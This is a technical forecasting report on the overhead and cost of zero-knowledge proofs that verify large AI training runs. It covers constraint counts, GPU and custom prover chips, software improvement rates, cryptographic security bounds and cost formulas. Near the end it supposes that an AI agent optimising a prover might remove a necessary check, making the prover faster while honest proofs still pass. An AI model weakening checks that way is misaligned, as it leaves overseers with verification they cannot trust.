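Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one multiplication and the addition that follows takes about 90 constraints, with a range of 50 to 150. A constraint is a small equation that the proof enforces. Roughly half of the 90 check the multiplication, and the rest check the addition and its rounding.

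In one matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, 2,048 tokens pass through a square weight matrix of width 16,384. The input, weight and output matrices have 336 million entries in total, but following every addition means checking 550 billion multiply-adds.

Suppose that each addition creates just one witness value, and that each value still takes 1,000 to 10,000 instructions. There is one addition for every two FLOP, so the witness has 0.5 values per FLOP, about 6,000 times as many as in integer training. This puts k between 6,500 and 65,000. Ninety constraints per multiply-add would give almost the same range if each constraint took 10 to 100 instructions.

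Those constraints could easily require more computation. At 1,000 instructions each, k would be about 590,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a current general-purpose prover handles about a million constraints per second on one GPU. At that speed, k for checking every operation would be about 18 billion.

Real chips may round less often than this. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) covers the matrix units in eleven Nvidia GPUs. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds four products to the running total before rounding, and the A100 adds eight. One check per eight products would lower k to between about 800 and 8,000.

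The full eightfold saving may not be achievable. Before adding a block of products, the chip shifts them to match the largest exponent, and it may drop the digits that no longer fit. An exact proof must then account for the digits dropped from each product. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the sum within one instruction is exact before its single rounding. Their code matched Nvidia's own matrix library bit for bit on recent GPUs, but both programs ran on the same matrix units, so the match can't rule out dropped digits inside an instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis tested for this better by comparing software models directly with the hardware.

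The constraint count also depends on how the chip rounds. The 90-constraint estimate assumes standard rounding after every addition, but Nvidia's matrix units don't follow the usual floating-point standard, and each chip generation may need its own set of constraints. The prover must also know the order of additions. Yang and colleagues reconstructed that order for Nvidia's closed library, and they report that DeepSeek-V4's training software already gives identical bits on every run. Fixing the order therefore looks feasible for frontier-scale training, but it doesn't reduce the work of proving the additions.

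One way to regain the n² advantage would be to accept a small error. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) extends sumcheck to claims that a sum is approximately equal to a stated value. The verifier chooses an error tolerance, and the larger a false claim's error relative to that tolerance, the less likely it is to pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this promising but say it still needs commitments that remain secure when values are approximate and an error bound tight enough to distinguish rounding from cheating. Such a proof would also certify a result close to the GPU's output rather than the exact bits.

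The developer could also change how the chip performs the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues describe the Ozaki scheme, which splits each floating-point number into 8-bit integers and multiplies those exactly. The chip then rounds only once per output, so the number of checks again grows with n² rather than n³. As with integer training, the developer must choose this method before the run. The matrix products take several times as much computation, but that increase is small compared with a k in the thousands.

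A reasonable floor on the overhead, k, for a bit-exact proof of an existing BF16 run is 10,000, with 1,000 as an optimistic case. At k = 10,000, proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $140 billion on the reference GPU. The floor is five times the middle starting value of 2,000, which fits an integer or fixed-point proof but not a bit-exact proof of BF16 training.

### Why working provers are far above the floor

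Part of the gap comes from model size, because developers tested the fastest inference provers on models much narrower than Llama 3.1 405B. For inference at a width of about 5,000, the same count gives a k of 5 to 53 before counting attention scores. If the 31-billion-weight model in Attestable's test has roughly that width, its k of 120 is 2 to 24 times the floor for its size. If the prover's work grew only with the number of values, moving to a width of 16,384 would by itself lower k from 120 to about 37.

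Older provers have much more room to improve. In the 803 seconds that zkLLM takes to prove a forward pass, one A100 pipeline could issue 7.8×10^15 integer instructions. That is well over 100,000 per witness value, even with a generous allowance for attention scores, whereas the count allows at most 10,000.

Much of this capacity goes unused because parts of the prover have to wait. Xia and colleagues found that, in lookups, the next calculation can't start until groups of threads finish. In elliptic-curve commitments, an operation on a large number often depends on the previous one. Conversions between forms of a polynomial used only 9% to 17% of the GPU's integer capacity, mainly because of how they access memory.

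Memory bandwidth would also limit a more efficient prover. On the A100, memory becomes the bottleneck when a calculation runs fewer than about seven integer instructions per byte moved. A prover that used only 1,000 instructions per value could therefore move about 140 bytes per value before memory limits it. That allows about nine reads or writes of a large number made of four 31-bit elements, which takes 16 bytes. In Xia and colleagues' tests, sumcheck already used 31% to 59% of the available memory bandwidth. Cutting its instructions by more than a factor of about two or three would gain little more unless it also moved less data.

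The count also leaves out the extra work of running a large system. It assumes every GPU stays busy, the witness fits in memory, and thousands of machines can share the proof without waiting for one another. It includes nothing for failed jobs, storing checkpoints, proving the initial weights and the order of the data, or hiding the witness from the verifier. Most of these should add a modest percentage to the work of a well-designed prover, but no one has measured them together at this scale.

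## Estimate what better hardware will contribute

Better hardware can make a proof cheaper in two ways, which forecasts often fail to separate. General gains in computing per dollar make a training run and its proof cheaper by the same factor, so k stays the same. Only hardware that speeds up proving more than training lowers k. New proving chips might plausibly cut k by a factor of about 3. Their designers report speed-ups of several hundred times or more, but mostly compared with CPUs rather than GPUs.

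### General gains in computing per dollar

Epoch AI estimates from its database of machine-learning hardware that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, with a confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The value to use for h is therefore 1.35. At that rate, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much computing after five years.

With k at 2,000, the price of proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would then fall from $28 billion to $6.2 billion. That would bring the fixed-run test closer to being met, but the price of the run would also fall, from $14 million to $3.1 million, so the proof would still cost 2,000 times as much as the run. Hardware prices can also rise for a while, as H100 rents did in early 2026.

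Using the same h for training and proving may overstate how much provers gain from better hardware. From the A100 to the H100, training speed grew about twice as much as the integer capacity that most provers rely on, so moving both the training run and such a prover to the newer chip would roughly double k. Chipmakers have improved the matrix units much faster than the rest of the chip, and a prover has to use those units to keep up with training.

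### Proving on the matrix units of AI chips

*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first GPU prover that does field arithmetic on the matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. The prover builds this arithmetic from low-precision matrix products and runs sumcheck and the encoding step of the commitment in the same form. It takes 0.215 seconds for a circuit with 2^25 (about 34 million) multiplication gates, each a small operation that the proof must check. That is 36.2 times as fast as the best earlier GPU code and 955 times as fast as a CPU.

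TensorZKP's speed works out to 156 million gates per second. If a gate takes about as much work as a constraint, this speed would lower k for checking every operation of a BF16 run from the earlier 18 billion to about 115 million, which is still far too high to be practical.

The effect on integer training is harder to estimate, because Lu and colleagues' headline test used a generic circuit rather than a neural network. Attestable's prover may also use the matrix units already, so dividing its k of 120 by 36 could count the same gain twice. Since anyone can already rent these GPUs, the forecast should count better use of their matrix units as a software gain rather than a hardware gain.

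*Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang et al., 2026) describes MORPH, a framework that runs proving work on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Large numbers are hard for these chips to multiply because digits must be carried one after another. MORPH avoids this by storing each number as its remainders after division by several small numbers. Divided by 5, 7 and 11, for example, 17 leaves (2, 3, 6) and 4 leaves (4, 4, 4). Multiplying the remainders separately gives (3, 5, 2), and 68 is the only number below 385 that leaves those remainders. MORPH then uses 8-bit matrix products to bring the result back within the range of numbers the proof uses. This made the arithmetic up to 90 times as fast as the standard method on the same TPUs, though that method used less than 1% of their computing capacity.

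MORPH speeds up two operations but does not produce a complete proof. The number-theoretic transform converts polynomials from one form to another, and multi-scalar multiplication combines elliptic-curve points into a commitment. Eight TPUs were up to 10 times as fast at the transform as a prover on one V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. They were at most 1.2 times as fast at multi-scalar multiplication, and were slower for 256-bit numbers.

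Tong and colleagues used enough TPUs to match the V100's power consumption, but k depends on how fast the same chips can train. The eight TPUs do 16-bit AI arithmetic about 59 times as fast as the V100, by the manufacturers' peak figures, so a tenfold gain in the transform would leave its k about six times higher on the TPUs than on the V100. MORPH makes TPUs usable for proving, but it is not evidence that they lower k.

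### Custom chips

The largest speed-ups come from chips that no one has manufactured. Their designers wrote detailed circuit descriptions, used design software to estimate the chips' area and power, and calculated their speed with simulators and analytical models.

*Accelerating Zero-Knowledge Proofs Through Hardware-Algorithm Co-Design*, by Samardzic, Langowski and colleagues, describes NoCap, a chip designed for proofs with hash-based commitments. These proofs use 64-bit numbers and avoid elliptic curves, but they are large, at about 8 megabytes. Generating a proof with 16 million constraints takes 94.2 seconds on a 32-core CPU and 0.15 seconds on a simulated NoCap.

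Two later designs target HyperPlonk, a proof system that combines sumcheck with elliptic-curve commitments and produces proofs of about 5 kilobytes. *Need for zkSpeed* (Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that is 801 times as fast as a 32-core CPU in simulation. *zkPHIRE* (Daftardar, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed-up of 1,486 times for a more flexible successor.

| Design | Evidence | What it speeds up | Gain over a CPU | Gain over other hardware |
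|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | Timed on a GPU | A complete proof of a generic circuit | 955 | 36.2 over earlier GPU code |
| MORPH | Run on TPUs | Two operations | Not reported | Up to 10 and 1.2, for eight TPUs against one V100 |
| NoCap | Simulation | The proof, but not the calculation of the witness | 586 | 41 over PipeZK, an earlier chip design |
| zkSpeed | Simulation | The proof, but not the calculation of the witness | 801 | Not comparable |
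| zkPHIRE | Simulation | The proof, but not the calculation of the witness | 1,486 | 11.87 over an improved zkSpeed |

Most of zkPHIRE's 11.87-fold gain over zkSpeed comes from a change in the proof method. zkPHIRE supports gates that each express a more complex operation, so a proof needs fewer of them. In one blockchain workload, this cuts the number of gates from 2^24 to 2^19. It also cuts proving time on an ordinary CPU from 145.5 to 6.2 seconds. On the original gates, zkPHIRE is about 10% slower than the improved zkSpeed.

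### How to avoid counting a gain twice

These speed-ups are measured against CPUs, so forecasters cannot apply them to the starting values of 120 and 2,000, which already come from GPU provers. Dividing 2,000 by zkPHIRE's 1,486 would put k at about 1.3, but the 2,000 already includes much of that speed-up.

In tests by Daftardar and colleagues, one sumcheck took 6,770 milliseconds on a CPU, 571 on an A100 GPU and 7.6 in a simulation of their sumcheck unit. The unit is 891 times as fast as the CPU but only 75 times as fast as the GPU, because the GPU is itself 12 times as fast as the CPU. Multiplying 12 by 891 would count the GPU's gain twice and give a speed-up of more than 10,000, which no one has achieved even in simulation. For the chips in *SZKP* (2024), Xia and colleagues likewise list a gain of over 400 times against a CPU but only 12 times against a GPU.

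Even the factor of 75 may be due more to the GPU software than to the chip. This sumcheck needs roughly 200 million multiplications of 255-bit numbers. If each multiplication takes 250 integer instructions, an A100 could issue them all in about 5 milliseconds, and moving the data would take about as long. A well-written GPU program might therefore come close to the simulated unit's 7.6 milliseconds. Real programs rarely reach such limits, but the GPU software can clearly be improved. Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Chimera*, ran a simpler sumcheck almost three times as fast as the software library that Daftardar and colleagues used for their GPU test.

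TensorZKP is a stronger baseline for custom chips. NoCap's simulated speed is about 111 million constraints per second, less than TensorZKP's 156 million gates per second on a real GPU. The two counts are roughly comparable for circuits made of multiplications, though the proof systems differ. NoCap's advantage is that it would occupy only 46 square millimetres and draw only 62 watts. If the GPU drew 400 to 700 watts, NoCap would prove about 5 to 8 times as much per watt. That is a more realistic measure of what a custom chip adds than a factor of 586, although power is only part of the cost.

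### Why a fast component makes a smaller difference to the whole proof

Speeding up one operation leaves the time for all the others unchanged. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. If an operation takes a share p of the proving time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

In VeriLoRA, lookups take up to 39% of the proving time. Rounding to 40%, a chip that makes lookups 100 times as fast would give

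1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.66.

An infinitely fast chip would raise this only to 1.67. The result depends heavily on the prover, as the shares that Xia and colleagues measured show:

| Prover | Largest operation | Share of proving time | Overall gain if it becomes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | Calculating the witness | 44% | 1.8 |
| VeriLoRA, 64 tokens | Opening commitments | 47% | 1.9 |
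| ZKTorch, part of one layer | Commitment | 56% | 2.3 |
| Expander, one layer | Sumcheck | 80% to 85% | 4.8 to 6.3 |

Farheen and Tsoutsos saw the effect on real hardware with Chimera, which moves an existing prover's sumchecks from the CPU to a GPU. The sumchecks became 8 times as fast, taking 84 milliseconds instead of 673, but complete proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast. The complete proofs were for problems at least 128 times larger than the one used to time the sumchecks. If the sumchecks also became 8 times as fast at those sizes, they must have taken about 24% to 45% of the original proving time.

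Any part of a proof that a custom chip doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Daftardar and colleagues gave zkSpeed a separate unit for an operation that took 3.3% of the CPU's time, because without that unit the overall speed-up could not have exceeded 30 times. PipeZK, the older design that Samardzic and colleagues compared with NoCap, runs one of its two main operations up to 198 times as fast as a CPU and the other up to 78 times as fast. But it leaves part of the proof on the CPU, and Xia and colleagues list its overall speed-up as 5 to 10 times.

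NoCap, zkSpeed and zkPHIRE all receive the witness from a separate computer, which hardly affects their benchmarks but could greatly limit the speedup for AI. If calculating the witness takes 44% of the time, as in zkLLM, and stays on a GPU, then even an infinitely fast proving chip can make the whole job only 2.3 times as fast. Of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only one speeds up the witness calculation. None is built around lookups, and the three that were tested on neural networks ran only small image-recognition models. An integer training run would reduce the time spent calculating the witness, because the training chips could record much of it as they go.

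### Obsolescence, idle chips and memory

Proof systems change quickly enough that a chip could be out of date when it ships. Xia and colleagues note that within a few years the field has moved from elliptic-curve to hash-based commitments and from 256-bit numbers to much smaller ones. A 255-bit multiplier in zkPHIRE takes up about 36 times the area of a 64-bit multiplier in NoCap. If AI provers end up using 31-bit numbers, most of the larger multiplier's area would be wasted.

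Programmable chips reduce this risk with a modest loss of speed, judging by zkPHIRE's 10% slowdown on the older gates. zkPHIRE can handle new kinds of gates, but it still depends on sumcheck, elliptic curves and numbers of a fixed size.

The cost of designing a chip is probably not the main obstacle. Samardzic and colleagues put total investment in proving hardware at over $100 million. A proof of a 10^25 run costs $1.7 billion at a k of 120, so a chip that cost $100 million to design would recover that cost if it made that one proof 6% cheaper.

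Idle time is more of a problem, because a developer can rent GPUs for a proof and then release them for other work, whereas a proving chip can only prove. If a chip does six times as much proving per dollar as a GPU when always busy, but is used only a quarter of the time, its cost is spread over a quarter as many proofs and its advantage falls from 6 times to 1.5 times. Blockchain companies could use the spare capacity, but many need small proofs that thousands of computers can check. A training proof has few verifiers and can be larger, so the best chip for one use may be wrong for the other.

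Memory sets a limit that faster arithmetic cannot remove. Xia and colleagues found that a VeriLoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it could not fit on a 40-gigabyte A100, but it finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of the server's main memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, with a model of only 270 million weights.

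The earlier count gave about 3.4 billion witness values for 2,048 tokens in a layer the size of one in Llama 3.1 405B. They would fill about 14 gigabytes as 31-bit numbers or 109 gigabytes as 256-bit numbers, not counting attention scores and working space. A prover can split a layer into pieces, but then it has to move more data. Daftardar and colleagues acknowledge that zkPHIRE would need better ways of supplying data for machine-learning proofs.

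Custom chips also need the same expensive high-speed memory as GPUs. In zkSpeed's simulations, adding sumcheck units stopped helping once they used all the available memory bandwidth. A proving chip can save money by leaving out the GPU's unused circuits, but it can't save much on memory.

### Low, middle and high hardware contributions

The hardware contribution is the total factor by which new chips lower k, after allowing for their price.

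| Case | Hardware contribution | What it assumes | k, starting from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | No custom chip pays off, and provers on AI chips only keep pace with training | 2,000 |
| Middle | 3 | Custom chips do 80% of the proving work six times as cheaply, and the rest stays on GPUs | 670 |
| High | 10 | Programmable chips speed up every part of the proof, including the witness, and stay busy | 200 |

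The middle case applies Amdahl's law to the estimated advantage per watt, which gives 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 6) = 3. Accelerating 80% of the proving time is realistic only if calculating the witness takes a small part of it, as in VeriLoRA (16% at 2,048 tokens) but not in zkLLM. The high case is slightly above the range of 5 to 8 and would need simpler chips to be cheaper as well as more efficient. The outcome could be worse than the low case, since k would rise if provers kept relying on ordinary integer instructions while training speeds grew faster than integer speeds.

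The gains from proving chips are one-off. Spread over five years, they equal a factor of 1.25 a year in the middle case and 1.58 in the high case, but extending those rates for another five years would count the same chips twice. General price-performance gains are separate. In the middle case, five years of proving-chip gains (a factor of 3) and cheaper computing (a factor of 4.5) would together lower the price of proving a 10^25 run from $28 billion to about $2.1 billion.

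New chips could also lower the floor of 10 for integer training, to about 3 with the middle hardware contribution and about 1 with the high one. At about 1, faster arithmetic stops helping because memory traffic becomes the main limit.

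## Estimate how fast proof methods and software will improve

Better methods and software have lowered the cost of proofs much faster than better chips have. Published results imply annual gains of about 2 to more than 100 times, depending on which two provers a forecaster compares. For large language models on GPUs, the gain is roughly 3 to 6 times a year after rough corrections for hardware and batch size. A reasonable middle value for the relative improvement rate, a, is 5, with a low case of 2 and a high case of 10. These values cover only methods and software, so the one-off gain from chips built for proving is additional.

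### Two series for language models

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, is a common test for provers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times as fast as ZKML, a system from April 2024. ZKML therefore took about 77 minutes. The two conference presentations were 16 months apart, which implies a speedup of about 50 times a year.

DeepProve followed in May 2026, eleven months after Qu and colleagues first posted their paper. It proves 174 tokens per minute, or one every 0.34 seconds. zkGPT's proof took 72 times as long, but Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that proves a single token, and a model has to process the whole prompt to produce that token. If the prompt had 32 tokens, zkGPT took 0.78 seconds per token processed, and DeepProve is only 2.3 times as fast. Even that gain could disappear, because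 DeepProve's published rate leaves out the time spent recording intermediate values, which tripled the total time in one test.

The step from zkLLM to FlashProve is a better guide, because both systems prove large models on GPUs and both results can be converted to k. Between the two, k fell from about 1,900 to 107, a factor of 18. FlashProve came about two and a half years after zkLLM was first posted, or about two years after it was presented at a conference, so k fell by a factor of 3.2 to 4.2 a year.

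Two corrections to this comparison have opposite effects. zkLLM ran on an A100, and moving it to an H100 could have roughly doubled its k, because training speed rose more than integer speed between those chips. But FlashProve's test used a much larger batch. Razzaq reports 17 tokens per second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24, so batching alone cut FlashProve's k from about 680 to 107. A larger batch would have lowered zkLLM's k too. The earlier timings suggest it would have fallen to about 1,200, if zkLLM's proving time has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of tokens.

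| Comparison | Total gain | Time between results | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML to zkGPT | 185 | 16 months | 50 |
| zkGPT to DeepProve, per token produced | 72 | 11 months | 106 |
| zkGPT to DeepProve, if zkGPT processed 32 tokens | 2.3 | 11 months | 2.4 |
| zkLLM to FlashProve, as published | 18 | 2 to 2.5 years | 3.2 to 4.2 |
| zkLLM to FlashProve, with zkLLM on an H100 | 36 | 2 to 2.5 years | 4.2 to 6.0 |
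| zkLLM to FlashProve, with a large batch for zkLLM | 11 | 2 to 2.5 years | 2.6 to 3.3 |

zkLLM may also have proved less of the computation than FlashProve does, in which case the true gain is larger than the table suggests.

### Where the gains came from

**Sumcheck for matrix products.** Early provers turned a neural network into a general-purpose circuit. In *The Cost of Intelligence* (2023), Cao, Cosby and colleagues tested six proof systems, most of them general-purpose, on small networks and called for a custom prover. A plain circuit includes every multiplication in a matrix product, whereas sumcheck lets the prover work mainly with the matrix entries. Multiplying a 768-by-768 weight matrix in GPT-2 by the activations for 32 tokens takes 19 million multiplications, but the two input matrices and their product have 640,000 entries, about 30 times fewer. With 1,024 tokens, the ratio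 is about 280.

**Proving a whole answer at once.** A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A prover that repeated the full computation for each token of a 100-token answer would process 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 tokens. DeepProve and FlashProve wait until the answer is complete and then prove all 100 tokens in one pass. This greatly reduces the work of proving inference but offers almost nothing for pre-training, which already processes known text in a single pass. In training, it would help only with the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

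**Better lookups.** Without a lookup, a prover can show that a number fits in 16 bits by committing to each bit separately. With a modern lookup argument, the prover commits to only a few extra values. One popular method, logUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the prover looks up 4, 7 and 7 in a table containing 4, 5 and 7, and the verifier randomly picks 10. The looked-up values give 1/(10−4) + 1/(10−7) + 1/(10−7) = 5/6. The table entries, weighted by how often the prover used them, give 1/6 + 0/5 + 2/3, which is also 5/6. A value outside the table would almost certainly make the sums differ. Training needs many lookups for rounding, so this gain carries over well.

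Multiplying 31-bit numbers takes far fewer instructions than multiplying 256-bit ones, although security requires larger random numbers, which offset part of the gain. Small fields became practical when provers replaced elliptic-curve commitments with faster ones based on hashing.

Faster commitments matter more for training than for inference. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights of its 400-billion-weight test model. An inference provider can spread that work over about 16 million requests, but a training prover would have to repeat it at every step. With 4 million tokens per step, the commitment would add about 6.5% to FlashProve's time for the forward pass, compared with less than 0.1% in the earlier zkLLM example. The percentage is higher because FlashProve has made the rest of the proof faster and its test model is much larger.

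The weights don't fit in the GPU's memory, so much of FlashProve's gain from batching probably comes from loading them once for many requests. The benefit is nearly exhausted at 24 requests. A batch of 64 is only another 11% faster and, according to FlashProve's documentation, is unreliable on 80-gigabyte GPUs. Training batches are already large, so a training prover would have this benefit from the start and could not count on it for later improvement.

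### Proofs of Ethereum blocks

Ethereum, a public blockchain, offers a second series with a more standard workload. It adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and several teams compete to prove that each block follows the rules. They use zkVMs, provers that can handle any ordinary program. Ethproofs, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, publishes the results.

The often-quoted 45-fold fall in cost comes from the Foundation itself. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports it alongside a fall in proving time from 16 minutes to 16 seconds. But Ethproofs (2025), in its review of the same year, reports a 15-fold fall in cost in one place and a drop from $1.69 to less than a cent per proof, which is at least 169-fold, in another.

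Prices probably explain some of the disagreement. Ethproofs used to multiply each proving time by the March 2025 hourly price of a similar cloud machine, which the prover team chose. In a note on its new price index, Ethproofs (2025) calls the old model inaccurate and unverified. The new index uses the same price for every team, the median rent of an Nvidia RTX 5090, which is typically $0.37 to $0.47 an hour.

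Using a fixed hourly GPU price gives a more consistent estimate. Most teams cut the proving time on a single GPU from 16 minutes to less than 60 seconds. At $0.42 an hour, that lowers the cost from 11 cents to 0.7 cents, a factor of 16. Some of this gain came from hardware, because the standard GPU changed from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, which has about 1.3 times as many cores and 1.8 times the memory bandwidth. Dividing 16 by each of these ratios separately leaves a software gain of about 9 to 12 times in ten months, or 14 to 20 times a year.

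Results from larger clusters show how much the choice of period matters. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* reports that the system took 10.3 seconds per block on average in May 2025, using 200 RTX 4090s. By December, four teams could prove 99% of blocks within 10 seconds on clusters drawing less than 10 kilowatts, enough for about 17 RTX 5090s at full power. After the same hardware correction, that is a gain of roughly 7 to 9 times in little more than half a year. At that rate, the gain over a full year would be more than 30 times, but the teams were racing to meet a target that the Foundation had set in July, and the pace is unlikely to last.

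### Why the Ethereum rate may not carry over

Some of the advances behind the Ethereum results would help any prover, such as the improved lookups, faster sumcheck and new hash-based commitments listed in Aligned Layer's *The year of zkVM real-time proving*. Others reduce the work a zkVM must do to prove which instruction a program ran next and what it read from memory, both of which can change from block to block. A conventional neural network performs the same operations in the same order at every step, so a prover specialised for neural networks never had that overhead.

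Ethereum provers also had unusually favourable conditions, with seven competing zkVMs, a public leaderboard and a customer waiting for the result. No comparable benchmark exists for proofs of training. A government or a large developer could create one, which would be a good reason to expect faster progress.

### Why past rates probably overstate future ones

Early improvements to a prover often remove unnecessary work. For example, replacing a general-purpose circuit with sumcheck can cut the work by a factor of 100, but only once. zkLLM's proving time is still far above the estimated floor, so much waste remains, but each large gain leaves less to remove.

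Headline results also tend to compare a new prover with a weak one. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that FlashProve is 5,500 times as fast as earlier methods. According to Razzaq, the comparison is with open-source systems on the same 400-billion-weight model, a size they were probably not designed for. Measured by k, FlashProve improves on zkLLM by a factor of 18. The Ethereum figures have a similar problem. Kadianakis reports that provers on the target hardware finish 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, whereas ethpanda's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗* gives 87% across the whole network.

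Publication dates can also distort a trend. Cao and colleagues first published their benchmark in January 2023 and posted it to a cryptography archive in May 2026. A forecaster who used the later date would treat three-year-old timings as current and conclude that provers had barely improved.

Results for training itself show no usable trend. zkDL, from 2023, has a k of at most 33,000, and Kaizen, from 2024, has a k of more than 10 million. The two are not comparable, because Kaizen ran on ordinary processors, proved a different kind of network and combined the proofs of successive steps, which zkDL did not do. Any value of a for training therefore has to be based on data from inference or Ethereum.

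### Security requirements can raise the cost again

Many fast provers rely on an assumption that mathematicians recently weakened. In a hash-based commitment, the prover extends its data into a longer list using a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the data as a polynomial and evaluates it at extra points. The verifier opens a few random positions to test whether the list is close to a valid one. The number of openings needed depends on how likely each one is to expose a bad list.

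Suppose the list is four times as long as the data. Under the most optimistic conjecture, each opening misses a bad list with probability about 1/4, so 50 openings give 100 bits of security. The classic proven bound gives a probability of about 1/2, so the verifier needs 100 openings for the same security. The prover could keep to 50 openings by making the list 16 times as long as the data, but encoding and hashing would then take about four times as much work.

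*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several of the optimistic conjectures, and *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for a common type of code. Neither result shows that the proven bound is the best possible. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what is still unknown between that bound and the disproved conjectures. Kadianakis warns that a prover advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. Recovering those 20 bits would take about 25% more openings, and reaching the Foundation's target of 128 bits would take 60% more.

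This is less of a problem for proofs of training than for Ethereum. A blockchain has to send each proof to thousands of computers, so the Foundation wants proofs of no more than 300 kibibytes by the end of 2026. A training proof has few verifiers, so it can be much larger. The main extra work would come from combining many proofs, because the prover must prove that it checked all the openings. In the earlier example this step added about 3%, so doubling the openings would add roughly another 3%.

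Provers that use elliptic curves risk having to move from 256-bit to 384-bit numbers, which would increase the small multiplications in each large one from 64 to 144, a factor of 2.25. Training proofs also need lasting security, because a developer might publish commitments now and produce the proof years later. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. If the commitments from a finished training run became open to a similar attack, a later proof could not be trusted.

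Fixing a software error can also slow a prover down, because the fix may add a check. But most of these security-related slowdowns happen only once. If they double the work of proving over five years, they divide the yearly factor a by 1.15, for example lowering it from 5 to 4.4.

### Will AI speed this up?

AI already does much of the engineering. According to 杨, Claude did most of the work on FlashProve, including the code, testing, review and papers. About 95% of the repository, nearly 400 megabytes, consists of formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. People still played an important part, and Anthropic lists eight human authors, including researchers from EPFL, MIT and two companies that build blockchain provers.

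Public contests also suit agents because a computer can score every attempt. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invites people to use their agents to work on a proven security bound for a Reed–Solomon problem, and Lean checks each submission. The Foundation credits earlier contests of this kind with advances in proving speed but gives no figures.

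Speed is easier to score than security. If an agent removes a necessary check, the prover gets faster and honest proofs still pass every test. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a missing check in a library for OpenVM, a zkVM, that let a dishonest prover forge certain elliptic-curve equations. An AI auditor found the error, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. Formal proofs like those in FlashProve offer a stronger safeguard if they cover the code that runs.

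Faster engineering brings k closer to its floor of about 10 for integer training, but doesn't lower that floor. Lowering it would take new mathematics, such as a way to commit to fewer intermediate values. AI systems settled long-open mathematical problems in 2026, so this is a real possibility, but nobody can predict when it will happen. A better proven bound for Reed–Solomon codes would mostly recover the efficiency lost when the conjectures failed.

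FlashProve's gain over zkLLM already includes Claude's work, so multiplying the measured rate by a separate AI factor would count some of AI's contribution twice. AI can also make training software more efficient, which raises k and partly offsets AI's improvements to provers. The reference GPU trains at about 40% of its peak, so this effect can't exceed a factor of 2.5 on the same chip, and provers can improve by more than that.

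### The range for a

| Case | a | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | A few research groups work on training provers, most inference gains turn out to be specific to inference, and stricter security uses up part of the rest |
| Middle | 5 | Training provers adopt the methods of the fastest inference provers, and AI agents do much of the engineering |
| High | 10 | Governments or developers fund a shared benchmark and several competing teams, as happened with Ethereum |

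The middle value is towards the upper end of the measured range for large language models, but it is reasonable for a forecast that starts at a k of 2,000, because FlashProve's code is public and people building a training prover can copy what works. Going from 2,000 to FlashProve's level in two years would by itself require an a of about 4.3. A forecast that starts at 120 already includes those gains and should normally use 2. Progress could also be slower than the low case, since k will not fall at all if nobody builds a training prover for large models.

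A high rate can't last long. Starting from 2,000, an a of 10 would reach the floor of 10 in 2.3 years. For bit-exact proofs of floating-point training, the high starting value of 500,000 is only 50 times the estimated floor of 10,000. The rate for that case can't be measured because no two comparable provers exist, so a forecast should use an a of 2 until someone builds and times a prover.

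## Calculate the dates

With the middle inputs, someone could prove a training run of 10^25 FLOP for $1 billion in 2028. A proof that costs 10% as much as the run never becomes possible, because the estimated floor on the overhead is a hundred times too high. Proving the largest current run for $1 billion is also impossible, because a run of that size costs more than $1 billion even without the proof.

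These results come from three short formulas, one for each test of affordability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| k | Overhead factor today | 120, 2,000 or 500,000 |
| f | Floor below which the overhead cannot fall | 10 for an integer run, 10,000 for a bit-exact proof of a BF16 run |
| a | Factor by which the overhead falls each year | 5 from a start of 2,000 (range 2 to 10); 2 from the other starts |
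| h | Factor by which computing per dollar improves each year | 1.35 |
| g | Factor by which the largest run grows each year | 3.5 (range 2 to 5) |
| C | Cost of the training run today | $14 million for 10^25 FLOP, $140 million for 10^26, $1.4 billion for 10^27 |
| s | Share of the run's cost that the proof may take | 10% |
| B | Budget for the proof | $1 billion |
| t | Years from December 2026 until the test is met | The result |

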